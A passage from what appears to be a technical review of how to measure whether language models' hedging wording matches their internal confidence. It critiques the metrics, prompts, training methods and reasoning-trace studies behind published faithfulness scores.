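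If empty bands did count as 0, cMFG would fall as accuracy rose across datasets, because easy datasets produce high confidence and leave more bands empty. Liu and colleagues found a negative correlation between cMFG and accuracy for most of their models, including −0.55 for Tulu3-70B. Counting empty bands as 0 could also explain the positive correlations between cMFG and the Brier score.

The right response to such a value is to inspect the underlying answers, correct the calculation if it is wrong, and report the average with and without the dataset if the cause remains unclear. Dropping HaluEval after seeing the scores would be no better than leaving it in without comment.

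#### Choosing the best prompt on the test data

The "best" rows in the same study use whichever of five prompts scored highest for each model and dataset. Some of the resulting gain is real, because different prompts may suit different tasks, but some is luck. If five prompts were equally good and each score had a standard error of 0.02, the highest of the five would exceed their true score by about 0.023 on average.

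For OLMo2-13B, an open model, the best single prompt averaged 0.54 over the ten datasets, while picking a prompt for each dataset gave 0.59. For GPT-4o-Mini, picking a prompt for each dataset raised the average only from 0.51 to 0.52. The published averages do not show how much of OLMo2-13B's 0.05 gain would remain on new questions. An evaluator can test this by choosing the prompt on half of the questions and reporting its score on the other half.

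Liu and colleagues use these rows mainly as a baseline for their own prompting method. The selection does no harm there, because it inflates the score their method has to beat. But quoting the same rows as a measure of how faithfully a model hedges is misleading, because users don't switch prompts according to the benchmark a question came from.

#### Correlations between averages

A correlation between decisiveness and confidence can be computed over answers or over dataset averages, and the results can be very different. Suppose a model's decisiveness is 0.9 on every answer in an easy dataset and 0.5 on every answer in a hard one, and its average confidence in the two datasets is also 0.9 and 0.5. The averages match perfectly, but decisiveness never varies within a dataset, so the model's wording cannot help a reader decide which answers to check. Pooling the answers does not fix this.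 If confidence ranged from 0.8 to 1.0 in the easy dataset and from 0.4 to 0.6 in the hard one, with equal numbers of answers, the pooled rank correlation would still be 0.87.

Conversely, a correlation over dataset averages would show no skill for a model that hedged exactly the answers it should in every dataset but had the same average decisiveness in each.

Liu and colleagues calculate each model's correlation between decisiveness and confidence from dataset averages. The correlations range from −0.22 to 0.65. The 0.65, for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, is not evidence that the model's hedges distinguish stable answers from unstable ones. Liu and Cohan likewise correlate the confidence behind each hedge with cMFG across datasets, and get values from −0.66 to 0.68. Those values describe how datasets differ, and any fault in the cMFG scores also affects them.

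Evaluators should report the rank correlation over answers within each dataset, then the average over datasets. Liu and Cohan recommend averaging correlations with the Fisher transform, which converts each one with the inverse hyperbolic tangent, averages the results, and converts back. For correlations of 0.9 and 0.1, this gives 0.66, compared with a plain average of 0.50. When the methods differ this much, the individual correlations are more informative than either average. If the model never varied its wording in a dataset, that dataset has no correlation to include. Evaluators should list it separately, because leaving it out would hide the worst case.

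### Intervals for the final score

Liu and colleagues report standard errors of 0.01 or less for their prompting method. These measure how much the score varied across differently worded versions of the prompt, not how much it would vary with different questions. A reader needs to know the variation across questions to interpret a 0.02 difference between two models.

Resampling the questions answers this directly:

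1. Within each dataset, draw as many questions as it contains, at random and with replacement.
2. For every question drawn, keep all of its data together: the answer, its assertions, their ratings and the repeated answers, for every model and prompt.
3. Recompute everything from that sample, including the bands, the choice of best prompt if there is one, the constant baseline and the average over datasets.
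4. Repeat at least 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

To compare two models, the evaluator computes the difference between their scores in each round, using the same questions for both. The interval for the difference is usually narrower than one calculated from the two models' separate intervals, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. The procedure needs no new answers or ratings.

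Resampling also exposes fragile scores. A band with a single answer will be empty in about 37% of the rounds, so if the score depends heavily on that answer, the interval will be wide. Resampling cannot correct bias, so if noise in the confidence estimates lowers every score by 0.05, the whole interval will be 0.05 too low.

Such an interval applies only to new questions of the same kinds. The spread across datasets gives a rough guide to how much the average might vary with new kinds of question. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's best-prompt scores on the ten datasets range from 0.51 to 0.72, and their average of 0.62 has a standard error of about 0.02 if we treat the datasets as a random sample of possible tasks. Many of the differences between the leading models are no larger than that, so their order could easily change with a different choice of ten datasets.

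## Long answers and reasoning traces

A biography or a chain of reasoning can contain dozens of claims. The evaluator has to decide what counts as one claim before rating them, and that decision also determines each claim's weight in the final score.

### Where to cut

Scoring the whole answer as one unit is the simplest option but also the riskiest. *CLAIR-Fin* (2026), which presents a system for verifying financial answers, warns that this can let an unsupported figure go unnoticed in a well-supported narrative.

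Splitting a long answer into sentences is easy and needs no extra model. Partly for this reason, *LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains models to add a confidence score after each sentence. But a sentence can contain two claims. The paper's fact-checker grades each sentence from 0 to 10, and a 5 can mean that half of the sentence is right. A confidence of 0.5 would match that grade exactly, although a reader would take it as an even chance that the whole sentence is true.

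Decisiveness ratings work best on single claims, but splitting an answer into claims can remove its hedges. The prompt in *CREDENCE* (2026) guards against this by requiring the model to keep each claim's modality and reporting verb. But it also splits "A because B" into two claims, A and B. "Sales fell, probably because the price rose" would become "sales fell" and "the price rose", losing the causal link, which was the only part the writer hedged. A rubric in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) covers whether each claim still has the time, attribution and conditions it needs. An evaluator of confidence could add hedges to that list.

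Splitters also add context so that a claim makes sense on its own. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) puts this context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". This is worth copying because a rater can then see which words the answer didn't assert.

### Which hedge governs which claim

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to write hedged paragraphs. The paper includes the model's biography of Rory Byrne, a Formula 1 car designer, which contains several hedges that are hard to assign.

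The model gives 75% confidence that Byrne was a chief designer for "teams like Ferrari and McLaren". If 0.75 is the chance that both teams are right, each team alone must be at least that likely. If the two claims are also independent and equally likely, each has a probability of about 0.87. Assigning 0.75 to both would then understate the model's confidence in each.

The model is also "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland". A splitter would give each country 0.5, but Byrne was born in South Africa. The sentence expresses doubt about which of the two countries it was, but firmly implies that it was one of them.

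Near the end, the answer includes a general disclaimer that the details of his career are unclear. A rater who sees one sentence at a time will not apply this disclaimer to the earlier claims, and neither will a rater who sees a long document in pieces, which is how the fact-checking method *TriQua* (2026) handles long texts. A workable rule is that a general disclaimer lowers the decisiveness of claims that have no hedge of their own and does not change the others.

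*TriQua* also stores details such as dates as qualifiers of a main claim, and a qualifier cannot modify another qualifier. In "born in Honolulu, probably in 1961", the hedge applies only to the year. If the year is a qualifier, "probably" has to attach to the whole claim, including Honolulu. Making the year a separate claim allows "probably" to attach to the year alone.

### Comparing answers that make different claims

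Two biographies that a model writes of the same person may share only half their claims, so a resampled answer can support a claim, contradict it or omit it. Suppose 6 of 20 resampled biographies repeat a claim, 1 contradicts it and 13 omit it. The claim's confidence score is 0.95 if only contradictions count against it, 0.30 if omissions count fully against it too, 0.63 if each omission counts as half a contradiction, and 0.86 if the biographies that omit it are excluded.

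When an answer omits a claim, that is poor evidence of doubt, because omissions mostly depend on what the model happened to include. But ignoring omissions can give an invented detail high confidence. If one biography mentions a made-up award and the 20 others don't mention awards, no answer contradicts the claim, so its confidence is 1.0.

Asking a direct question about each claim avoids most of this, because every new answer then has to address the claim. With 20 repeats per question, a paragraph with ten claims would need 200 short answers. The questions also need careful wording. "Which award did Byrne win?" presupposes that Byrne won one, so "Did Byrne win any awards, and if so which?" is better.

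Band and colleagues used resampling to produce training text. They drew several long answers to each prompt and had Claude 2 merge them into one paragraph, with hedges based on how often each claim appeared. An answer found in 90% of the samples would get much firmer wording than one found in 5%. This works well for the paragraph's main question, because nearly every sample addresses it. For side details, frequency again reflects both the model's confidence and how likely it is to mention the detail at all.

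Zhang and colleagues give every model the same finished text and ask for a confidence score after each sentence. Because the content is identical, the scores are directly comparable, but they measure a model's confidence in a text it was given, not how it words its own answers.

*SelfReflect* (2025) tests whether a summary conveys a model's range of answers, without matching claims. It hides words in the model's sampled answers and checks whether they can be predicted as well from the summary as from the samples. In its example, most samples name Röntgen as the first Nobel laureate in physics, but some name others. A summary that mentions only Röntgen is penalized on the words of the other answers. The test does not identify which claim a summary overstates.

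### Dilution

Suppose an answer about a medicine makes ten claims. Nine are trivial, such as the drug's name and what it treats, and their decisiveness matches the model's confidence exactly. The tenth states the maximum dose with a decisiveness of 1.0, but the model's confidence in it is 0.2. The average gap is 0.8 ÷ 10 = 0.08, so the answer's faithfulness is 0.92.

An answer in which all ten claims are off by 0.08 also scores 0.92, and nobody would notice its errors. A hundred answers like the one about the medicine would have an MFG of 0.92, although every one of them would mislead the reader about the dose. Padding makes the score better still:

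| Way of scoring the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| average of the ten claims | 0.92 |
| average after adding ten more trivial claims | 0.96 |
| dose weighted twice as heavily as each other claim | 0.85 |
| dose weighted five times as heavily | 0.71 |
| dose weighted ten times as heavily | 0.58 |
| worst claim only | 0.20 |

Weighting claims by importance is reasonable in principle, but nothing in the answer determines whether the dose should get a weight of two or ten. The evaluator should set the weights before seeing any scores, using a rule that others can apply, such as a fixed higher weight for claims that directly answer the question. The evaluator should also report the unweighted score alongside the weighted one.

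Scoring an answer by its worst claim avoids having to weight the claims, but it penalises long answers. If the model's true confidence is 0.5 in every claim and its wording matches, sampling error with 20 repeats will still produce an average gap of about 0.21 for the worst of ten claims and about 0.27 for the worst of forty. A better summary for a dataset is the share of answers with at least one claim overstated by more than a large threshold, such as 0.5, since sampling error rarely produces a gap that large. Longer answers still have more chances to fail, but this is reasonable because they also expose the reader to more claims that could be overstated.

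### Scoring a reader's forecasts

Band and colleagues avoided both segmentation and weighting by scoring what a reader can do with the text. By their definition, a model is linguistically calibrated if its answers let readers make calibrated forecasts about related questions. Their test has four steps:

1. Take a question with a known answer and turn it into an open request, such as "Write a paragraph about" its subject.
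2. Have the model write the paragraph.
3. Give the paragraph and the original question to a reader, who assigns probabilities to possible answers and ignores any outside knowledge.
4. Compare the reader's highest probability with whether that answer is correct, and compute ECE over many questions.

The reader decides which hedge applies to which claim. The choice of questions is a form of importance weighting, and a claim that no question covers has no effect on the model's score. In the medicine example, a question about the dose would expose the error in full, but if the questions covered all ten claims equally, the dose would again count for only a tenth of the score.

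The researchers first trained Llama 2 7B to imitate the merged paragraphs. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the logarithm of the probability that a simulated reader gave to the correct answer. They used ECE for evaluation instead, because the logarithmic score can be infinite. The comparison model was also Llama 2 7B, trained with reinforcement learning to be correct but not to hedge.

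| Test | Accuracy, comparison model | Accuracy, calibrated model | ECE, comparison model | ECE, calibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trivia, simulated readers | 63% | 65% | 0.367 | 0.108 |
| trivia, human readers | 60% | 60% | 0.404 | 0.116 |
| science exams, simulated readers | 56% | 57% | 0.439 | 0.213 |
| biomedical questions, simulated readers | 38% | 39% | 0.620 | 0.342 |
| biographies, claim by claim | 40% | 47% | 0.601 | 0.266 |

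The biography test used no questions. Instead, Claude 2 split the text into claims and gave each a confidence, using a list of phrases and their usual probabilities as a guide. Band and colleagues attribute at least part of the higher accuracy on this test to vaguer claims, which are easier to get right.

In every row, the comparison model's accuracy and ECE add up to 1, so readers gave its unhedged answers a confidence of almost exactly 1.0. The instruction to ignore outside knowledge probably contributed. If readers had used 0.78, the average that human raters gave one plain statement in the study by Tao and colleagues, the comparison model's ECE on trivia would have been about 0.15. Much of the improvement therefore depends on how much confidence readers assign to unhedged answers.

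A fairer baseline is the model that only imitated the merged paragraphs, which already hedged. Its ECE on trivia was 0.166 with simulated readers and 0.163 with people. Training on readers' forecasts lowered this to 0.108 with simulated readers and 0.116 with people, a smaller but more convincing gain. The researchers' plots also showed accuracy rising with confidence over a wide range, so the model was not just conveying its average accuracy every time. However, many of its hedges were percentages, which leave readers little to interpret.

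*Reliable Decision Making via Calibration Oriented Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) applied the idea to systems that look up documents before answering. Adding a retrieved document made decisions more accurate but also raised ECE, so measuring only accuracy would have missed the growing overconfidence.

Later work has mostly moved away from using readers. Zhang and colleagues argue that hedges embedded in text are hard to evaluate systematically, so their models write a confidence score after each sentence. Liu and colleagues, in their 2026 study of metacognitive feedback, also use numbers, but then have another model rewrite the answer with matching hedges. Numbers make the training signal easier to compute, but a reader or judge is still needed to check whether the hedges in the rewritten answer convey the intended confidence. The *UNCLE* benchmark (2025) keeps the focus on wording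 and tests whether models express uncertainty selectively in long and short answers.

### Measuring confidence inside a reasoning trace

A reasoning model's written reasoning, or trace, often runs to thousands of words. Gani and colleagues asked whether the wording of each step matches the model's confidence at that point. They used seven models and five datasets: AIME, SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions), HLE (expert questions in many fields), LegalBench (legal reasoning) and MuSR (reasoning about short stories). Only QwQ-32B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 were tested on all five datasets. The other models were used for narrower comparisons.

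The researchers split each trace at blank lines and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the decisiveness of each step as a whole, because they were interested in the reasoning process rather than its factual claims. This makes the score depend on formatting. If a model writes "I'm not sure about this case", leaves a blank line and continues "So n = 12", the judge rates these as two steps, one doubtful and one firm. The judge's ratings had agreed only moderately with people's on long texts.

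They estimated intrinsic confidence in three ways. The hidden-state estimator starts from the probabilities of the words the model wrote and uses the model's internal activations to select the ones most relevant to the previous step. It then smooths the result, giving the current step 40% of the weight and the running value 60%. If confidence drops from a steady 0.9 to 0.3 for one step, the estimator outputs 0.66 for that step. Decisiveness is not smoothed, so a hedge rated 0.3 on that step would show a gap of 0.36, even though it matches the actual drop in confidence.

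The token-probability estimator, DeepConf, averages the log-probabilities of the five most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) at each point, reverses the sign, divides by 8 and caps the result at 1. The score is high when the alternatives are very unlikely, but it isn't a probability. A token with a 99% chance, followed by four alternatives at 0.25% each, scores 0.60. Five tokens at 20% each score 0.20, while five at 2% each score 0.49, even though the probability is then spread across more tokens. The researchers chose 8 to fit the range they observed. With a divisor of 10, the smaller DeepSeek model's average confidence would fall from 0.77 to a little over 0.6, and every gap would change too.

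The resampling estimator keeps the trace up to a given step and has the model continue from there ten times, for up to 200 tokens each. A small judge model then decides whether each continuation is consistent with the original step. Gani and colleagues did this for at most 20 steps per trace, which can take 40,000 tokens. Keeping the same opening avoids having to compare traces that take different routes, but it also fixes every earlier choice. If a model makes a doubtful assumption that it would repeat half the time, and the next nine steps follow automatically, the average confidence over these ten steps is 0.95, although a fresh attempt would reach the same conclusion only about half the time.

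Resampling confidence can be higher for a wrong answer than for a correct one. In one MuSR example, QwQ-32B gave a wrong answer after three steps and received a confidence of 1.0, while the DeepSeek model gave the right answer after 147 steps and received 0.535.

The rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence differed across estimators on the same traces. It was 0.631 over whole traces and 0.445 over steps for token probabilities, 0.104 over whole traces and 0.163 over steps for resampling, and 0.210 over steps for the hidden-state estimator. The high correlation for token probabilities may come partly from the wording, since many words can follow "maybe" and few can follow "2 + 2 =". If so, hedged text would get lower confidence regardless of the model's uncertainty about the claim.

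Average cMFG* scores also depended on how the model's confidence was estimated. For the two main models, they were 0.78 and 0.76 with token probabilities, roughly 0.1 higher than with resampling. In one LegalBench trace with an average decisiveness of 0.565, faithfulness was 0.87 with token probabilities, 0.75 with hidden states and 0.62 with resampling. An evaluator could therefore conclude that the same text matches the model's confidence well or badly, depending on the estimator.

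The traces understated confidence more often than they overstated it, the reverse of the usual pattern in short answers. Confidence exceeded decisiveness in 65% of cases with the hidden-state estimator, 54% with token probabilities, and about half with resampling. Prompts that asked for faithful hedging raised accuracy but left average cMFG* almost unchanged. On AIME, for example, the strongest prompt raised the smaller DeepSeek model's accuracy from 63% to 77%, while its hidden-state cMFG* went from 0.79 to 0.78.

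### What reasoning training does to the wording

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions of them trained on long traces from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives values before and after that training.

| Model and dataset | Decisiveness | Hidden-state confidence | cMFG*, hidden states | Median length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME | 0.793 → 0.634 | 0.882 → 0.881 | 0.819 → 0.694 | 1,300 → 9,900 |
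| Llama 3.1 8B, SuperGPQA | 0.804 → 0.463 | 0.841 → 0.888 | 0.821 → 0.529 | 800 → 7,300 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AIME | 0.974 → 0.750 | 0.943 → 0.927 | 0.914 → 0.783 | 900 → 9,600 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SuperGPQA | 0.959 → 0.584 | 0.911 → 0.925 | 0.884 → 0.642 | 800 → 8,100 |

Decisiveness fell sharply in all four comparisons, while confidence barely changed. Gani and colleagues conclude that the training made the models sound more cautious without making them less confident.

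The numbers support a narrower conclusion. The researchers scored only the reasoning when a model put it in a separate block, and otherwise scored the whole output. The comparison may therefore be between finished answers and working notes, which people also word more tentatively. Both confidence estimators in this comparison rely on token probabilities, which may rise in a long trace simply because it keeps returning to its own earlier text. Results from the resampling estimator would have been a useful check, but the researchers did not report them here.

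### Is "wait, let me check" a hedge?

"Perhaps it is 12" expresses doubt about a claim, but "Wait, let me check" may express doubt or simply introduce a routine check. Researchers classify such phrases differently. *Steering the Teacher* (2026), which is about training reasoning models, groups "hmm" with "maybe" as hedging, while *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups "hmm" with "wait" as self-correction.

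Routine checks create a gap between confidence and decisiveness because of how the two scores are defined. If a model always verifies its result at a certain point, that step will recur consistently under resampling and get a confidence near 1. A judge that reads the step as doubtful might rate its decisiveness at 0.2. The confidence score applies to the decision to check, while the decisiveness score applies to the result being checked.

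Take a ten-step trace with a confidence of 0.9 throughout. Seven steps make claims that the judge rates 0.9, and three are checks.

| Treatment of the three checks | Average decisiveness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| rated as doubt, 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| rated as firm statements, 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| left out as procedure | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Gani and colleagues' prompt makes low ratings likely for steps phrased as questions, because its only example made up of questions has a score close to 0. A check such as "What if n is odd?" could therefore be rated as extreme doubt. But checks misread as doubt would have to be very common to explain the whole fall in Llama's average on SuperGPQA. If its other steps kept their old average of 0.804 and every check received 0.2, checks would need to make up 56% of all steps to bring the average down to 0.463. The published averages are not enough to determine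 whether checks were that common.

There is good evidence that many of these phrases do not reflect doubt about the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut traces after each sentence and forced the model to answer immediately. They kept only the traces where reasoning clearly changed the model's confidence in its answer. In those traces, confidence usually jumped in a single sentence and then stayed high. The jump came after 13–23% of the trace for a Gemma model and 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. The text after the jump still contained frequent hedging and rechecking.

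To test whether the later text mattered, they altered 20% of its numbers. The gpt-oss model kept its answer in 95% of the AIME traces, compared with 61% when they altered the text before the jump and removed the rest. This is strong evidence that the answer had usually settled, but it doesn't show that the checks are worthless, because a check that finds no error should leave the answer unchanged.

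Expressions of doubt in a trace can also redirect the reasoning that follows, whatever the model's confidence was when they appeared. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports that inserting statements of low confidence into traces from four open models steered them away from wrong lines of reasoning. The models were poor at noticing their errors unprompted, and they corrected fewer than 40% even when told where the errors were.

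Hedges still carry information about correctness once they are separated from checks. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, counted the two separately in traces from seven models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Their score is

hedges ÷ (checks + 1)

so six hedges and two checks give 2, while six hedges and five checks give 1. The idea is that a check may resolve the doubt. The score had a mean AUROC of 0.75 for predicting wrong answers, about the same as the models' stated percentages. Combining the two raised it to 0.79. Traces without any hedges, a quarter of the total, led to correct answers 96% of the time, compared with roughly 75% for the others. Some of that difference probably comes from easier questions, which give a model less reason to hedge.

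The same study shows that an evaluator needs to know whether a provider supplies full reasoning traces or summaries. Three of the seven models showed only summaries. Hedges were absent from 35% of these summaries, compared with 18% of full traces, and the rate ranged from 1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 53% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A summary may leave out hedges that the full trace contained, so how decisive it sounds depends partly on the summariser.

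Before rating a trace, the evaluator should label each step as a claim, a check, a question or a plan, and compute faithfulness on the claims alone. The evaluator should report the share of steps in each class with the score, so that readers don't mistake a change in style for a change in calibration. The final answer should be scored separately, because a user who reads only the answer can miss doubt that the trace expressed faithfully. In the LegalBench example, the trace includes "Wait, but maybe the prior holding didn't address this exact scenario", but the answer that follows is a legal explanation that expresses no doubt and ends in "No".

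## What published scores show and how far to trust them

Most published faithfulness scores come from two overlapping groups of researchers, at Google and Yale, who also designed the metrics and several of the methods for raising the scores. Independent replication therefore matters more than usual.

### Two benchmarks of short answers

In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested Gemini Nano, Pro and Ultra, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo on two sets of factual questions. PopQA's questions are mostly about obscure films, books and people, and Natural Questions contains queries from real users. The table shows the range of cMFG across the five models for each of four prompts.

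| Prompt | PopQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| plain | 0.52–0.54 | 0.54–0.57 |
| give a vaguer answer if unsure | 0.51–0.53 | 0.53–0.54 |
| hedge if unsure | 0.51–0.70 | 0.53–0.59 |
| hedge if unsure, with four examples | 0.52–0.63 | 0.53–0.57 |

Only two of the 40 scores are above 0.60. Gemini Ultra scored 0.70 on PopQA, but adding four examples of good hedging to the same prompt lowered its score to 0.53, slightly below its score with the plain prompt. Adding the examples raised GPT-4's score from 0.58 to 0.63. Because four examples can change the scores this much, each score reflects both the model and the prompt.

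None of these models hedged under the plain prompt, even though some hedging was warranted: the most consistent model had an average confidence of only about 0.8 on PopQA. The models are now mainly of historical interest.

In 2025, Liu and colleagues extended the test to 16 models: Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-Mini and 14 open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, OLMo2 and Tulu3 families. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets, under a plain prompt and four differently worded requests to hedge. The datasets included questions on obscure facts, school science and mathematics, as well as unanswerable questions.

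With the plain prompt, the models' average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, with an overall average of 0.45 across the 16 models. With whichever prompt scored best on each dataset, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.62, with an overall average of 0.57. Even the highest of these scores is no evidence that the hedges tracked the model's confidence, because a model that expressed 50% confidence in every answer could score 0.75.

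In a regression on all 800 scores, the four wordings of the request had nearly equal effects, and model size had a slight effect. All the factors together explained about 37% of the variation in the scores.

Some of the finer conclusions have little evidence behind them. Liu and colleagues scored Tulu3-8B after each of three stages of training, the last of which used reinforcement learning. The best-prompt averages were 0.52, 0.53 and 0.55, which they take as a sign that reinforcement learning may help models follow requests to hedge. But the improvement disappears when the prompt stays the same across stages. The averages were 0.40, 0.40 and 0.38 with the plain prompt, and 0.46, 0.48 and 0.43 with the simplest request.

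Only 16 of the 32 correlations that Liu and colleagues report between cMFG and ECE or the Brier score are below 0.25 in absolute value, and those for the Tulu3 models range from 0.30 to 0.66. Liu and colleagues say that most are below 0.25, and they take these weak correlations as evidence that faithfulness and factual calibration are distinct.

### A fall that probably came from the yardstick

Liu and colleagues applied three methods for improving factual calibration to four models on four datasets, and the results are the oddest numbers in their 2025 study. Without these methods, cMFG was between 0.51 and 0.62.

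| Method | How it works | cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| temperature scaling | stretches or compresses the model's probabilities | 0.47–0.69 |
| Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR) | estimates uncertainty from word probabilities, giving relevant words more weight | 0.10–0.17 |
| Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) | has the model state facts and reflect before giving its confidence | 0.17–0.29 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that leading calibration methods "harm faithful calibration". That is very unlikely to explain SAR's lower cMFG, because SAR only calculates a number for an existing answer and doesn't change the text. It can lower cMFG only if that number replaces the confidence estimated from 20 repeated answers. The paper doesn't describe this step for SAR or FaR, but one of its appendices contains nearly the right experiment.

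There, Liu and colleagues replaced only the confidence estimate, again on PopQA. These are the results for two models that had been asked to hedge:

| Source of the confidence estimate | GPT-4o-Mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| agreement among 20 repeated answers | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| probability of the whole answer | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| probability the model gives to "True" when asked about its answer | 0.41 | 0.07 |
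| stated confidence, one guess | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| stated confidence, four guesses | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 20 answers with stated confidence, combined | 0.04 | 0.10 |

A new yardstick can therefore take GPT-4o-Mini from 0.57 to 0.04 without any change in how it words its answers.

The arithmetic also supports this. All 16 SAR scores and seven of the 16 FaR scores are below 0.20, the lowest cMFG possible when all ten bands contain answers, so some bands must have been empty. This would happen if the substitute score put nearly every answer at one end of the scale. For example, if it put every answer near 0.1 and the answers' decisiveness averaged 0.95, cMFG would be about 0.15 with empty bands skipped.

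A reversed scale is one possible cause. Liu and colleagues give the formula for the second row of the table as 1 minus the answer's probability, which measures doubt. If a script used that number as confidence, the answers the model was surest of would look like the worst mismatches. Liu and colleagues calculated SAR with the same software library, LM-Polygraph. Only the code can show whether the scale was reversed.

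FaR is harder to judge because it is a prompt and may also change the wording. Its result will remain unexplained until someone separates the two effects by rescoring its answers against agreement among repeated answers. Anyone using a different confidence estimate should first fit it to the usual one on separate questions, or compare only rank correlations, which don't depend on the scale.

### Prompts about self-knowledge

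MetaFaith, the 2025 paper's title method, is a way of writing system prompts, the instructions a model receives before the user's question. GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes the prompts from a template, using one of three strategies. The first tells the model to reflect on its confidence before answering. The second tells it that it has high "metacognitive sensitivity", meaning an accurate sense of its own uncertainty. The third adds the 17 hedges from the Fagen-Ulmschneider survey, with their probabilities.

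The third strategy worked best, and Liu and colleagues tested it on 14 models. The models' average cMFG was between 0.39 and 0.60 with a simple request to hedge, and between 0.63 and 0.69 with MetaFaith. Changes in accuracy ranged from −4 to +8 percentage points, with an average gain of about one point.

The advertised gain of "up to 61%" is for Tulu3-70B, whose average score rose from 0.39 to 0.63. The starting average includes scores of 0.14 and 0.13 on two sets of exam questions, MMLU and SciQ. Scores that low probably reflect empty bands more than bad hedging. Without those two datasets, the gain is 41%. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, about half of the gain came from HaluEval, where the score rose from a suspicious 0.00 to 0.68. Its average on the other nine datasets rose from 0.59 to 0.65.

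Liu and colleagues tested whether the text about self-knowledge mattered by removing it from the prompts and keeping the list of hedges. On PopQA, the list alone produced between half and about three-quarters of the gain. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, scored 0.53 with the simple request, about 0.69 with the list, and about 0.73 with the list and the text about self-knowledge.

Three graduate students who work with language models also compared MetaFaith's answers with those from the simple request. For each of 120 questions, they saw three answers from each version and chose the version that conveyed confidence in a more helpful, reliable and informative way. They chose MetaFaith 83% of the time, with a margin of error of about seven points, so chance is unlikely to explain the preference. Showing three answers was a good idea because it let the students see some of the model's consistency.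 But the comparison did not control for the amount of hedging, so the students may simply have preferred answers that hedged more. It also did not test whether the hedges helped anyone spot an error.

Other prompting strategies achieved less. Liu and colleagues tried 12 of them on five models and three sets of factual questions, and none improved a model's average score by more than about 0.08. Step-by-step instructions and worked examples with reasoning were among the best. Some strategies lowered the score, as when four examples without reasoning reduced Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.60 to 0.55.

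### Training, steering and rewriting

In 2026, Liu and colleagues reran Eikema and colleagues' fine-tuning on hedged answers with the original code. They compared it with MetaFaith and with a method of their own, reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF). RLMF training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes 32 answers to a question, with a confidence from 0 to 1 after every sentence.
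2. A judge model measures how consistent each sentence is with repeated answers.
3. Each answer earns a reward that depends mostly on the squared gap between the stated and measured confidence. Correct answers, factual calibration and correct formatting earn smaller rewards.
4. The model predicts how well its stated numbers match its measured confidence. Among answers with above-average faithfulness, those with more accurate predictions count for more in training.

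The fourth step multiplies an answer's advantage in faithfulness over the other 31 by 1 + *Z*, where *Z* is 1 minus the squared error of the prediction. An advantage of 0.20 becomes 0.40 if the prediction is exact and 0.35 if it is off by 0.5. After training, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rewrites each sentence with hedges that match the sentence's number.

The table gives averages over ten datasets for two models with 8 billion parameters. Each cell shows cMFG\*, accuracy and the Brier score, in that order.

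| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| none of these methods | 0.60, 31%, 0.33 | 0.54, 55%, 0.31 |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67, 28%, 0.36 | 0.63, 51%, 0.29 |
| fine-tuning on hedged answers | 0.66, 31%, 0.29 | 0.67, 38%, 0.41 |
| reinforcement learning without step 4, numbers | 0.77, 40%, 0.20 | 0.51, 59%, 0.26 |
| RLMF, numbers | 0.84, 41%, 0.26 | 0.83, 57%, 0.19 |
| RLMF, rewritten with hedges | 0.82, 41%, 0.26 | 0.83, 57%, 0.19 |

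Fine-tuning on hedged answers raised Qwen3's score by 0.13 but lowered its accuracy by 17 points, while Llama lost no accuracy. Qwen3 scored 0.57 on PopQA, the dataset used for training, and 0.48 on the similar SimpleQA, but between 0.66 and 0.75 on the other eight datasets. These results don't support Liu and colleagues' claim that the method works mainly on questions like those in its training data.

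RLMF scores much higher than the rest and exceeds the 0.75 that constant hedging can reach when confidence covers the full scale. On PopQA, Liu and colleagues plotted stated against measured confidence and found that RLMF worked about equally well at every confidence level. This is the best published evidence that a model can learn to report its own consistency.

The size of the improvement is less certain, for four reasons. First, the comparison for Llama may mix two scores and two judges. All 20 of the dataset scores for Llama without training, in the "none" and MetaFaith rows, are identical to the cMFG scores in the 2025 paper, but the 2026 paper labels them cMFG\*. The Qwen3 results are safer to rely on because the earlier study did not include that model.

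Second, before the reinforcement learning, the models went through supervised training on 1,800 answers drawn from all ten test datasets, with the measured confidence after each sentence. The paper nevertheless describes the method as generalising from a single training dataset. Without the supervised training, Qwen3's average was only 0.69.

Third, they chose the best of about 15 saved versions of each model by its score on PopQA test questions. This could inflate the PopQA result but should matter less for the other nine datasets.

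Fourth, the claim that RLMF improves on standard reinforcement learning by "up to 63%" is based on Qwen3, which scored 0.83 with RLMF and 0.51 with standard reinforcement learning. For Llama the gain was 9%. Standard reinforcement learning, which omits step 4, had left Qwen3 worse than it started. The researchers report that such training often produced nonsensical text after an unclosed formatting tag, so part of Qwen3's gain probably comes from avoiding broken output.

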